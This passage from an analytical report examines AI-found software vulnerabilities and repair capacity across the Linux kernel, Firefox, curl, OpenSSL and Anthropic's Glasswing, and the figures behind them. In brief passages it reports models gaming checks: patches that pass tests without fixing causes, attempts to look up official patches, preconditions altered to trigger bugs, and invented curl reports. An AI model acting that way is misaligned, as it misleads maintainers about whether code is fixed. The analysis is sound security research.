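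Their finds more than tripled because the search improved, so neither 300 nor 600 was close to the number of bugs available, and there is no reason to think that 1,000 is. It is unclear from the account whether the later totals include the earlier finds, or how many of the bugs maintainers had confirmed. Confirmation matters because raw AI findings often need checking. Tan (2026), whose team triaged more than 1,000 kernel bugs, warns in *From Findings to Fixes* of false positives, duplicates and reports that nobody can reproduce.

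In a later search with a stricter test, an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct kernel flaws in November and built a working attack for each that gave it full control of the machine, at about $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. People were already publicly discussing about a third of the flaws, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. The other 600-plus were apparently new, even after most of a year of record fixing, so the supply of undiscovered flaws was far from depleted.

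### Growth curves and the data for 2027

Three growth curves fit the weekly figures for 2026 equally well. For the end of 2027, an exponential curve that doubles every 170 to 220 days gives a multiplier of about 25, a straight line that adds 1.0 every 100 days gives about 8, and a curve that has levelled off by then gives about 5.

Those figures correspond to multipliers of roughly 13, 6 and 5 in the middle of 2027, so an exponential rise should be obvious by then. The other two curves will be harder to tell apart, because the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was uncertain by about 0.6 either way.

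If the curve levels off, the cause could be either that fewer bugs remain or that developers can't fix them any faster. To tell which, researchers need the dates when reports arrived as well as the dates of the fixes. If reports pile up while fixes stay level, fixing capacity is the limit. If both slow down while people keep searching just as hard, fewer bugs remain. The mailing-list archive has the dates of public reports, but only the kernel's security team and national authorities have the dates of private ones.

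Comparing code of different ages will also help show whether the backlog is running out. If it is, and tools have stopped improving, the multiplier should fall in every age group, and proportionally faster in recent code. If the multiplier keeps rising in code from 2015 to 2018, better tools are still uncovering bugs faster than people can work through them.

### What a multiplier of 3 means for maintainers

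Beale also estimates how much repair work each multiplier would create if it lasted and the stock did not shrink. The present multiplier is 3.

Before 2026, about 63% of fixes to ordinary code concerned code more than six months old. If those fixes triple and the rest stay the same, the number of newly found bugs rises to 0.37 + 3 × 0.63 = 2.26 times the old number. Each fix also leads to more follow-ups. A fix used to lead to an average of 0.05 follow-ups in its first six months and another 0.04 by the end of five years, or 0.09 in total. If the later follow-ups also triple, the total rises to 0.05 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.17.

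Follow-ups can need follow-ups of their own, so each new bug leads to 1/(1 − 0.17) = 1.20 fixes altogether, compared with 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10 before. Total demand is 2.26 × 1.20 / 1.10, or about 2.5 times the historical level. Nearly all of the increase comes from new discoveries rather than faulty repairs.

Waiting times can grow much faster than the workload. In Beale's illustration, maintainers go from being busy 30% of the time to 75%, and the average wait for a fix becomes seven times as long. Nobody has measured how busy kernel maintainers are, so the sevenfold figure is only an example. Acceptance times had not lengthened by October.

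At a multiplier of 20 to 25, each fix would on average lead to at least one more, so the work would sustain itself. The exponential curve reaches that level at the end of 2027. But the multiplier would have to stay there for years, with no fall in the number of bugs left to find. That is hard to believe of old code that developers would be repairing at more than 20 times the normal rate.

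## LLM auditing at Firefox, curl and OpenSSL

The kernel's history records when developers fixed old bugs, but rarely which tool found them or how much searching it took. Three other heavily tested projects give more of that detail. Mozilla built its own auditing system for Firefox and counted what it found. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about successive AI scans of his code, including those that found little. A single company, AISLE, made most of the recent finds in OpenSSL.

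### Firefox's auditing pipeline

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sent Mozilla more than a dozen bugs that Claude had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, each with a small test case. Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours, and the two teams then searched the rest of the browser. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* counts 22 CVEs from this work, 14 of them for high-severity bugs, and 90 other bugs. Some of the minor ones were failed assertions, where a program stops because one of its own assumptions is false, which fuzzers often find too. Others were logic errors of kinds that fuzzers had not found in Firefox.

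Mozilla then built the system described earlier, in which a model reads a file, writes a test for a suspected bug and runs it. The engineers started small, asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes and watching it work in a terminal. Firefox handles each web page in a confined process called a sandbox, and an escape lets an attacker who has taken over that process reach the rest of the browser. Because the attacker is assumed to control the sandbox already, the model may rewrite the code that runs inside it, but nothing outside. According to Mozilla, fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding sandbox escapes.

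Once this worked, Mozilla ran many copies in parallel on temporary virtual machines and gave each one a file to search. People choose the files with help from automated signals, remove duplicates, rate each bug, and write and review the fix. Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers, put the total number of false alarms at fewer than 15 in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. In most of them, the model had changed some precondition to make the bug appear, for example by turning on a setting meant only for testing.

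The system doesn't depend on one model, so Mozilla could switch to Claude Mythos Preview as soon as it got access.

### The April peak

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

Of the 423 bugs, 271 were found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41. The remaining 111 split roughly equally among bugs that Mythos found and Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found in the same pipeline, and bugs found by other methods such as fuzzing. The pipeline therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, and Mythos found about 308 of those.

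Other models found only about 37 bugs, but Mythos isn't necessarily eight times as good at finding them, because Mozilla doesn't say how many files each model searched or for how long. The earlier models had also found some of the easier bugs before Mythos started, which would bias the comparison against Mythos.

Even without the pipeline, outside reports and bugs found by other methods came to about 78 in April, more than three and a half times the 2025 average. Many of the outside reporters were probably using AI as well. The monthly series also counts bugs by release date, so weeks of searching appear in a single month's total.

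### Firefox after April

If April's fixes had cleared most of a one-time backlog, monthly fixes should since have fallen back toward 21.5. Mozilla's second- and third-quarter newsletters give no monthly totals, but its security advisories list the vulnerabilities fixed in each release. Each entry covers at least one bug, so counting a month's entries gives a minimum number of fixes.

| Month in 2026 | Security bugs fixed | Releases counted |
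|---|---|---|
| February | 61 | all |
| March | 76 | all |
| April | 423 | all |
| July | at least 63 | Firefox 153 |
| August | at least 58 | Firefox 154 |
| September | at least 105 | Firefox 155 and the release at the end of the month |
| October | at least 244 | Firefox 158 and 159 |

The entries for Firefox 153 to 155 come from Mozilla's (2026) July, August and September advisories. The later counts come from news reports. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) gives 76 for the end of September, eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) gives 77 for Firefox 158, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) gives 167 for Firefox 159.

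The true totals for July and August could be much higher than the minimums, because Mozilla still grouped the bugs its own staff had found into a few entries without giving the number in each. Firefox 153 had three such entries and Firefox 154 had four. The three for Firefox 150 contained 316 bugs.

Mozilla has since begun to list each of these bugs separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) announced the change in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* without naming the first release it affected, so the jump from 77 entries in Firefox 158 to 167 in Firefox 159, two weeks later, may be partly due to the new listing method. The October minimum, which comes from two releases, holds either way and is more than eleven times the 2025 average.

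The surge was therefore not just one month's backlog. Excluding grouped entries, Firefox 154 had 54 vulnerabilities after a four-week cycle and Firefox 155 had 25 after a two-week cycle, or about 13 a week in both cases. People outside Mozilla also kept reporting vulnerabilities, including most of these. In April, outside reports came to about ten a week.

The numbers probably stayed high for two reasons. First, Mozilla had searched only part of the browser. Its spring scans concentrated on selected files and functions, and its engineers wrote that they had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Second, new models arrived. In early November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Even if all 81 were among the 167 fixed in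 Firefox 159, the other 86 would equal the number fixed in four average months of 2025.

The bugs have not become less serious either. Of the 271 that Mythos found for Firefox 150, 66% were high severity, 30% moderate and 4% low. For Firefox 159 the shares were 65%, 31% and 4%. If auditors were finding the dangerous bugs first, the high-severity share should have fallen. But auditors may keep choosing code where a bug would do the most damage, which would keep the share high even if dangerous bugs were getting scarcer.

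Bugs may still be running out in the files that Mozilla scanned first, but only an identical second scan could test this. Mozilla also planned to scan each change as developers add it, much as continuous fuzzing tests new code for crashes. The results would show how many bugs developers add, separately from the old ones.

The pipeline's logs contain more direct evidence of hardening. In recent years, outside researchers had several times escaped the sandbox through "prototype pollution", in which an attacker alters a shared template object that other JavaScript objects inherit from, and so changes how trusted code behaves. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and froze the templates by default. When its engineers read the logs, they found that the models had tried this route many times and that the frozen templates had blocked them. This is more informative to users than a bug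 count because it shows that a capable attacker failed, but it covers only one kind of attack.

### curl's AI reports

Curl used to pay for vulnerability reports through a bug bounty. When chatbots became common, people began sending polished reports of flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) includes one such report, in which the supposedly faulty function, the crash and the debugger output were all invented. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

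The reports that followed were much better. Stenberg wrote in the fall that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that every recent vulnerability report had involved AI to some extent (*curl on OSS-Scanner* and surrounding posts). In June, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *curl summer of bliss* and earlier posts). Better models are the obvious explanation, but ending the bounty may also have helped by removing the reward for guesses.

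The curl project was also running AI analyzers itself. Over eight to ten months, these tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs.

Then, in May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of source code for Stenberg. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, this produced 22 issues, of which curl confirmed one as a vulnerability.

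Two strong searches had now found only one vulnerability each, but other people were finding many more in the same code at the same time, so the low counts were weak evidence that few remained. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl release up to then. Four were of medium severity and 14 low, and one dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Curl's vulnerabilities are usually years old when people report them, so most of the 18 were probably in the code that Mythos had scanned.

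So a small yield from one scan is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain. The model's search varies with its instructions and with chance, and a hundred people with different tools cover far more than one person with the best tool. The small yield does suggest that the earlier AI tools had removed many of the bugs that a general scan finds first.

Curl's next release, on September 2, fixed nine vulnerabilities. The number was low partly because the maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than the 70-odd that Stenberg had projected in June. Over the past year or so, AISLE has accounted for 35 published CVEs, more than any other person or group in curl's history.

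A memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 mistakes (17%). This helps explain why so many survived years of fuzzing, because standard sanitizers rarely detect the other kinds.

One of the 22 October vulnerabilities was a memory error that curl rated high severity, its first such rating since October 2023. When a program uploaded data over HTTP/2, a malicious server could pause the upload and then cancel it in a way that left curl with a pointer to memory it had released. If the program then shut down its transfers in a certain order, the server's data could land in that memory and run as code. AddressSanitizer would have caught the error, but only if a fuzzer had produced the whole exchange. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it in September with the company's OSS Scanner. Stenberg thinks an attack would most likely cause a crash, since running code requires an upload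 of about 135 kilobytes and a memory layout that differs from system to system.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service modeled on OSS-Fuzz, repeatedly scans open-source projects that sign up. Curl joined at the end of October, and the first report, on November 5, listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities.

| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
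| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

The tool found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, a smaller share than in other reports that year. Part of the drop comes from curl's maintainers becoming stricter in the fall about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, to avoid issuing CVEs for problems that no real program would run into. A falling rate of confirmed vulnerabilities in late 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the code is cleaner.

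### The age of curl's vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Stenberg proposed a test for whether AI tools are bringing a project close to zero bugs. If the tools can find nearly everything, he argued in *Approaching zero bugs*, people should soon be reporting only newly introduced flaws. The average age of vulnerabilities when reported and the rate of bug fixes should both fall toward zero. He had made the first part of this argument in 2017, in *keep finding old security problems*, when only 31% of curl's reported vulnerabilities had been public for less than 1,000 days.

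Curl is unusually well suited to this test because Stenberg traces every confirmed vulnerability through the source history to the commit that introduced it. The resulting dates are more reliable than those from automated methods. His published figures cover all vulnerabilities reported up to each date.

| Date | Average age | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | over 7 years | – |
| December 2024 | – | 7.1 years |
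| July 2025 | about 8 years | about 6 years |
| March 2026 | 8 years | – |

The 2021 figure is from *fixed vulnerabilities were once created* (Stenberg, 2021), the 2024 figure from *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024), and the 2025 figures from *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg gave the latest average on Mastodon (as bagder) when he announced a flaw that had been in curl for 24.97 years. The median fell by about a year in the first half of 2025, but he thought it too early to tell whether this would last. In April 2026 he concluded that neither the ages nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall.

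The rate of bug fixes has since risen, which is the wrong direction for his test. Curl's September release contained 302 fixes from 70 days, or about four a day. In the fall, by his count, the project merged a little over 200 in more than three weeks, or about nine a day. The July holiday lowered the first figure, and OSS Scanner's report may have raised the second.

The all-time average age of curl's vulnerabilities would change slowly even if the tools worked perfectly. By May curl had published 188 CVEs, with an average age of about eight years when reported. If the next 62 had all been brand new, the average would still have been six years. The median or average age in the last twelve months' reports would show a change much sooner. In 2021 that figure was almost 1,000 days higher than the all-time average, so people were then finding older flaws than before.

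The average age would also fall if developers began adding more new bugs. Stenberg's second measure, the number of fixes, would reveal this. The evidence points clearly to fewer bugs only if both measures fall.

The severity figures are more encouraging. Before the HTTP/2 flaw, curl had published only two high-severity CVEs since 2021, and Stenberg noted in his October slides that new findings tend to be less serious. Hardening would produce this pattern if people had found most of the dangerous flaws. But AI tools have also made it easier to report minor flaws that nobody would once have bothered to write up, and more of these reports would lower the average severity without making users any safer. Counting medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities per year, with curl's rating rules held constant, would avoid this problem.

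### AISLE and OpenSSL

OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities in its release of January 27, 2026, and AISLE had reported all of them. OpenSSL rated one high severity, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity vulnerability was a buffer overflow in the code that reads CMS, a format for signed and encrypted data. An attacker could trigger it without a valid key. By AISLE's account, three of the 12 had been in the code since 1998–2000, and one came from SSLeay, the older library that OpenSSL grew out of. AISLE had also reported three vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in the fall of 2025.

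Like the 20-year-old flaw that Google found with a generated harness, these finds show that OpenSSL still had old flaws after years of fuzzing. One company reported every flaw in the January release, which suggests that its method was finding bugs that other methods missed.

Two releases, with three vulnerabilities in the fall and 12 in January, are too few to show a trend, and AISLE doesn't publish how much it searched for either one. If it kept searching just as hard and later releases contained few of its finds, that would suggest its tools had already found what they could. A drop could also mean AISLE had moved on to other projects, as vendors tend to do once a target stops producing announcements.

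### What a fair comparison would need

In all three projects, the tools changed during the auditing. Firefox moved from Opus to Mythos and then added OpenAI's models, and people ran at least six AI tools on curl's code in little more than a year. More people were also searching. As in the kernel, a high bug count could therefore come from many bugs remaining in the code, a better search or both.

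The projects are not typical either. Anthropic picked Firefox because it was widely used and already heavily scrutinized. OpenSSL attracts companies that want to show what their products can do. Stenberg publishes disappointing scans of curl as readily as successful ones, but empty results usually go unreported. A project that received hundreds of good reports and lacked the people to handle them might not publish anything either.

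OSS Scanner could come closest to a fair test, because Anthropic returns to the same projects. Its first pass on curl found 41 real problems. If the maintainers fixed these and Anthropic repeated the scan with the same model and budget, the two totals could go into the removal-capture formula. Anthropic would have to record which model it used each time. Stenberg says the company doesn't appear to disclose the model or how often it scans.

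## Whether repairs can keep up with AI-found bugs

Curl's maintainers had to sort through OSS Scanner's first report themselves and fix the 41 real problems in it. Finding a bug helps users only after someone confirms it, fixes it and releases the fix, and users install the fix. Several companies now publish enough about their AI-found bugs to show how many get through each stage.

### Anthropic's ledger

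Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 organizations search their own software for bugs with Claude Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates (any suspected flaw, before review) | 37,966 |
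| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had been through the firms, and the other 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Thousands of findings that the firms consider real have therefore not reached anyone who could fix them. Some are duplicates or already known bugs, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report them all. When it launched OSS Scanner, it wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

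Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is much more critical. Garrity studied the ledger in which Anthropic lists findings it has reported or plans to report. He found 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since then. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the rest as 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported.

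The gap is smaller than these figures suggest. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the review with the dashboard and points out that Anthropic knows of 629 patches, nearly three times Garrity's figure. The 217 and the 4,866 add up to almost exactly the total number of reports, so roughly 400 of the 4,866 must already have a patch. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

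The number of duplicates Anthropic recorded rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, mostly because it was correcting its own records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity also treats the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs first, which doesn't fit that definition. The rise still casts doubt on the headline total of 37,966 candidates, because if almost a quarter of the ledger's entries were duplicates, many of the candidates may be too.

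Low fix totals partly reflect how recent the reports are, since more than half of the ledger's open entries appeared after early September. The oldest reports are a better test. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to a statement that Coopersmith quoted. Even if all 629 patches known by November had gone to those early reports, about 60% of the reported vulnerabilities would have gone unpatched for more than five months. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic may since have removed some of these reports as duplicates and its patch count misses some fixes that maintainers make without an advisory.

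In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May. Most reports were still within its 90-day limit before publication, it was probably undercounting patches, and its reports were adding to the load on already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, and in November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities had passed the deadline.

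Repair was much faster when companies fixed their own code. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla, which also pays engineers to fix its own browser, fixed 423 in a month. The main obstacle in open source therefore seems to be a shortage of people with the time and authority to fix bugs, more than the nature of the bugs.

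### What maintainers can absorb

Bug reports to QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computers, surged around March 2026, according to *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026). Security reports used to go to an email address that one volunteer handled, which became unsustainable. In June the project moved them to its ordinary bug tracker, marked confidential, so that more volunteers could share the work. One account submitted 120 seemingly valid issues in a few minutes.

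Better reports can take longer to read. Bennée describes one of nearly 4,000 words, with a test program, about a fault in QEMU. If someone tampers with the data QEMU sends while moving a virtual machine, the receiving side shuts down. Without an expert in that part of the code, it is hard to judge whether the fault matters, and the report is persuasive either way.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about seven each on average, which would take at most a day to read at that rate. But the reports are not spread evenly, Anthropic is one of many senders, and maintainers have more work to do after reading each report.

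Some projects have changed their rules to save time. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, according to Cornelißen, though this means anyone can read about the flaws before they are fixed.

Funding has also started to arrive. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies to help maintainers sort and fix incoming bugs, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also set aside $35 million in model credits for organizations that help maintainers. The credits pay for scanning and drafting patches, but not for anyone to review the results.

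Meanwhile, maintainers will get less time to fix bugs that Anthropic reports. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, down from 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day rule was based on the assumption that two people would rarely find the same bug, but different models increasingly find the same ones. The new policy allows more time for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, and its deadlines don't apply to unreviewed reports such as OSS Scanner's.

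A month may be enough for many bugs, since Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch. But that average could include only bugs that maintainers had patched by then. The shorter deadline may push some projects to act sooner, but where nobody is available to write the fix, publishing at the deadline will give attackers the details of an unpatched vulnerability. As in Rescorla's argument, the case for publishing depends on rediscovery being common. Anthropic says the rediscovery rate is rising but doesn't publish it.

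### Ninety-nine checked reports

GitHub and Microsoft tried sending maintainers fewer and better reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot called Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced the remaining bugs by hand and worked out a fix for each, averaging about two days per project. By November 15 maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the pilot.

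The 56% fix rate is more than four times the share of Anthropic's reports with a known patch. Careful checking and a suggested fix probably explain part of the difference, but nobody tested the same bugs without the extra help. All six projects had also received money from GitHub's fund for securing open-source software, so they may have had more time than most projects. The published figures also don't show how many of the discarded findings were real.

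Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, offer a cost model that helps explain why this kind of checking matters. For a bug that ends in an accepted fix, the cost is

cost per accepted fix = (generating + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) / real bugs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates for $10,000, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each. Half are real, and each real bug then needs eight more hours of work, at the same rate, to fix, review and release. The total is $10,000 + $100,000 + $400,000, or $1,020 for each of the 500 fixes. If the model were free, the cost would fall only to $1,000 per fix. Cutting the eight hours to four would save $400 per fix.

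In the pilot, Microsoft and GitHub paid for most of the checking, which volunteers otherwise do. When Anthropic sends unreviewed findings, it saves its own reviewers' time, but the maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

### How OSS-Fuzz produces a patch

Automated repair could reduce the largest part of that sum. CodeMender, the agent that writes patches for OSS-Fuzz, starts from the crash details and the surrounding source code. According to Kilian and Ingram, it explores several possible root causes in parallel, settles on one and writes a patch. The system then compiles the patched program in an isolated environment, checks that the original input no longer crashes it and runs the project's tests to see whether the patch broke anything else.

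Only patches that pass go on to Google's reviewers. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that forbid AI-written code. Google has not said how many patches CodeMender has produced or how many of them maintainers have accepted, so it is unknown whether CodeMender has shortened repair times.

Other systems do publish figures. Sistany cites research tools that produce "plausible" patches for over 80% of the C and C++ vulnerabilities in standard benchmarks, and a vendor's claim that developers accept 60% to 70% of patches. A plausible patch stops the known attack and passes the existing tests, which is close to what OSS-Fuzz checks automatically. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the bug is gone.

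A patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug. Suppose a program copies a name from a file into a 64-byte buffer. The file states the name's length, and two parts of the program call the copying function without checking it. A fuzzer triggers a crash through the first part with a length of 300, and a model adds a line there that rejects lengths over 256. The crash disappears and every test passes. But a length of 100 still overflows the buffer, and the second part still accepts any length. The proper fix is to have the copying function check the length against the buffer's size, which protects every caller.

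### The FLAWED study

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested how often models make such mistakes. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities published between March and May 2026. These included a sandbox escape in Chrome, a Linux flaw called "Copy Fail" that gives a local user control of the machine, and a flaw in the mail server Exim that lets a stranger run code on it. The others were in Spring AI, Apache ActiveMQ and Google's Gemini CLI.

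All six already had official patches, which the researchers used as a standard and withheld from the models. The models wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it with the help of an automatic check, or explored the problem freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, including how accurate and complete they were. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack and introduced no wrong behavior.

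Both models had a low success rate. The researchers had expected more than 30% of patches to fail or create new vulnerabilities, and the results were worse. They concluded that highly automated repair is more likely to change a program's behavior, or to add or hide a vulnerability, than to fix the original one, which implies that fewer than half of the patches were clean. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Sometimes they fixed the vulnerability but subtly changed what the program did.

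The grading has a weakness, because the two models judged both their own patches and each other's. The researchers averaged the scores because the models graded their own patches differently. People examined the cases where the models disagreed, but a flawed patch would have counted as a success if both models missed the flaw. The researchers excluded attempts in which a model tried to look up the official patch, since this cheating would have inflated the success rate.

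These results probably don't apply to most bugs, because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose official patches changed several files, functions or code paths. The median fix for a kernel CVE changes seven lines. OSS-Fuzz's memory errors come with an input that triggers them, and many can be fixed just by adding a check. So far the kernel's mid-2026 fixes, many of them written with AI help, have needed about half as many early follow-ups as those of 2025. That would be surprising if most AI patches were faulty.

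Six bugs is also a very small sample, however many times the models attempted each one. If models could reliably fix two of the six, and the six were a random sample of hard bugs, the share of all hard bugs they could fix might be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Both companies have since released stronger models. The study is good evidence that passing tests is not enough to show that a complicated vulnerability is fixed, but it is weak evidence of how often AI patches fail overall.

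FLAWED advises keeping skilled engineers who know the code in charge of repairs. If hard bugs need the most expert review, automated patches will save the least time where engineers most need the help.

### Fixes that never reach a release

In the GitHub pilot, three quarters of the fixed bugs had not yet reached an official release. Some fixes never reach one. Many projects develop new features on a main branch and maintain released versions separately, so someone has to copy each security fix to the released versions, which is called backporting.

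Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched well-known open-source projects for fixes that were on the main branch but missing from the latest release. In an interview with Bressers (2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*), he put his results "in the thousands". He didn't break the figure down by severity or say how many of the projects had confirmed his findings, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

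In the most serious cases, the change description usually named the security advisory it addressed, so Nisimi could find the fixes by searching the project's history, as an attacker could. He thinks the maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security problem. Small teams often have no automatic system for copying fixes, or forget to use the one they have.

AI auditing makes this worse if it increases the number of fixes without adding people to backport them. It also makes missing backports easier to find, for defenders as well as attackers. A distributor that ships kernel updates every two weeks delays fixes by a further week on average, even if preparing each update takes no time, and the organizations running the software then have to install each one.

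That last stage was already getting worse before the AI surge. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which examined vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. Organizations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys, a security firm that contributed data to the report, found that the number of instances needing repair had grown by 78%. If the percentages apply to those instances, organizations repaired about a fifth more than in the previous year but still fell behind.

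### From unknown bugs to known ones

Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* argues that the main risk has therefore moved. Software used to be dangerous because of flaws that nobody had found, and now it is dangerous because of flaws that its makers know about and have not fixed. Sistany proposes judging a product by its coverage at release:

coverage = vulnerabilities fixed / vulnerabilities identified

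A company that identifies 100 flaws and fixes 60 has 60% coverage and knowingly ships 40. Sistany argues that those 40 are worse than 40 chosen at random, because developers tend to fix the easiest bugs first, leaving those that involve the design of the whole system, which can be the most useful to attackers. As one exception, Sistany notes that a memory error in code that reads untrusted files is often easy to fix and very useful to an attacker.

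The list of unfixed flaws is also a target, because anyone who steals it gets bugs that someone has already found, confirmed and ranked. The law does little to shorten the list. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, companies have had to report vulnerabilities since September 2026, but only once attackers are using them. Sistany found one rule that applies at an earlier stage, a US directive that can require federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days of identifying them on their own systems. It does not bind the companies that make the software.

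No software maker publishes its coverage at release, so the argument lacks direct evidence. Sistany relies on the Verizon figures on how quickly customers install patches, and acknowledges that they support the mechanism but don't measure it. The figures also date from 2025, before AI auditing grew rapidly, so they can't show that AI-found bugs caused the shift.

Kernel developers tripled their fixes to old code in 2026 without taking longer to accept them, so the capacity to repair is not as fixed as Sistany assumes. Attackers also exploit few of the bugs that AI auditors report. Garrity traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. Attackers often have easier options. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which 20% of breaches began with a software vulnerability and 22% with stolen credentials.

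Unknown bugs haven't gone away either, as OpenAI's November search of the Linux kernel showed.

Suppose a program has 500 undiscovered bugs, developers add no new ones, and maintainers can fix 50 a year. If a scanner finds 50 a year, 400 bugs remain after two years, all unknown. If it finds 200 a year, 400 still remain, but the maintainers know about 300 of them. The maintainers' knowing about those 300 bugs doesn't make them easier to exploit.

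Faster discovery helps in this example only if maintainers use it to fix the 100 worst of the 400 known bugs instead of whichever 100 turned up. It hurts if the list leaks or if disclosure deadlines make bugs public before anyone can fix them. Even without the list, an attacker with a similar model could find many of the 300 unfixed bugs, because a model found them.

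## Forecasts for LLM auditing and how far the fuzzing record applies

Forecasters disagree about what will happen now that defenders and attackers can both search code with AI. Some expect important software to run out of serious bugs, while others think that fixing bugs one at a time will never catch up. Fuzzing is the closest precedent. In OSS-Fuzz projects, it found a burst of bugs early on, then continued to find them at a low, steady rate, mostly from new code. AI auditing differs from fuzzing in ways that could make that pattern more or less likely to recur.

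### Forecasts that serious bugs will run out

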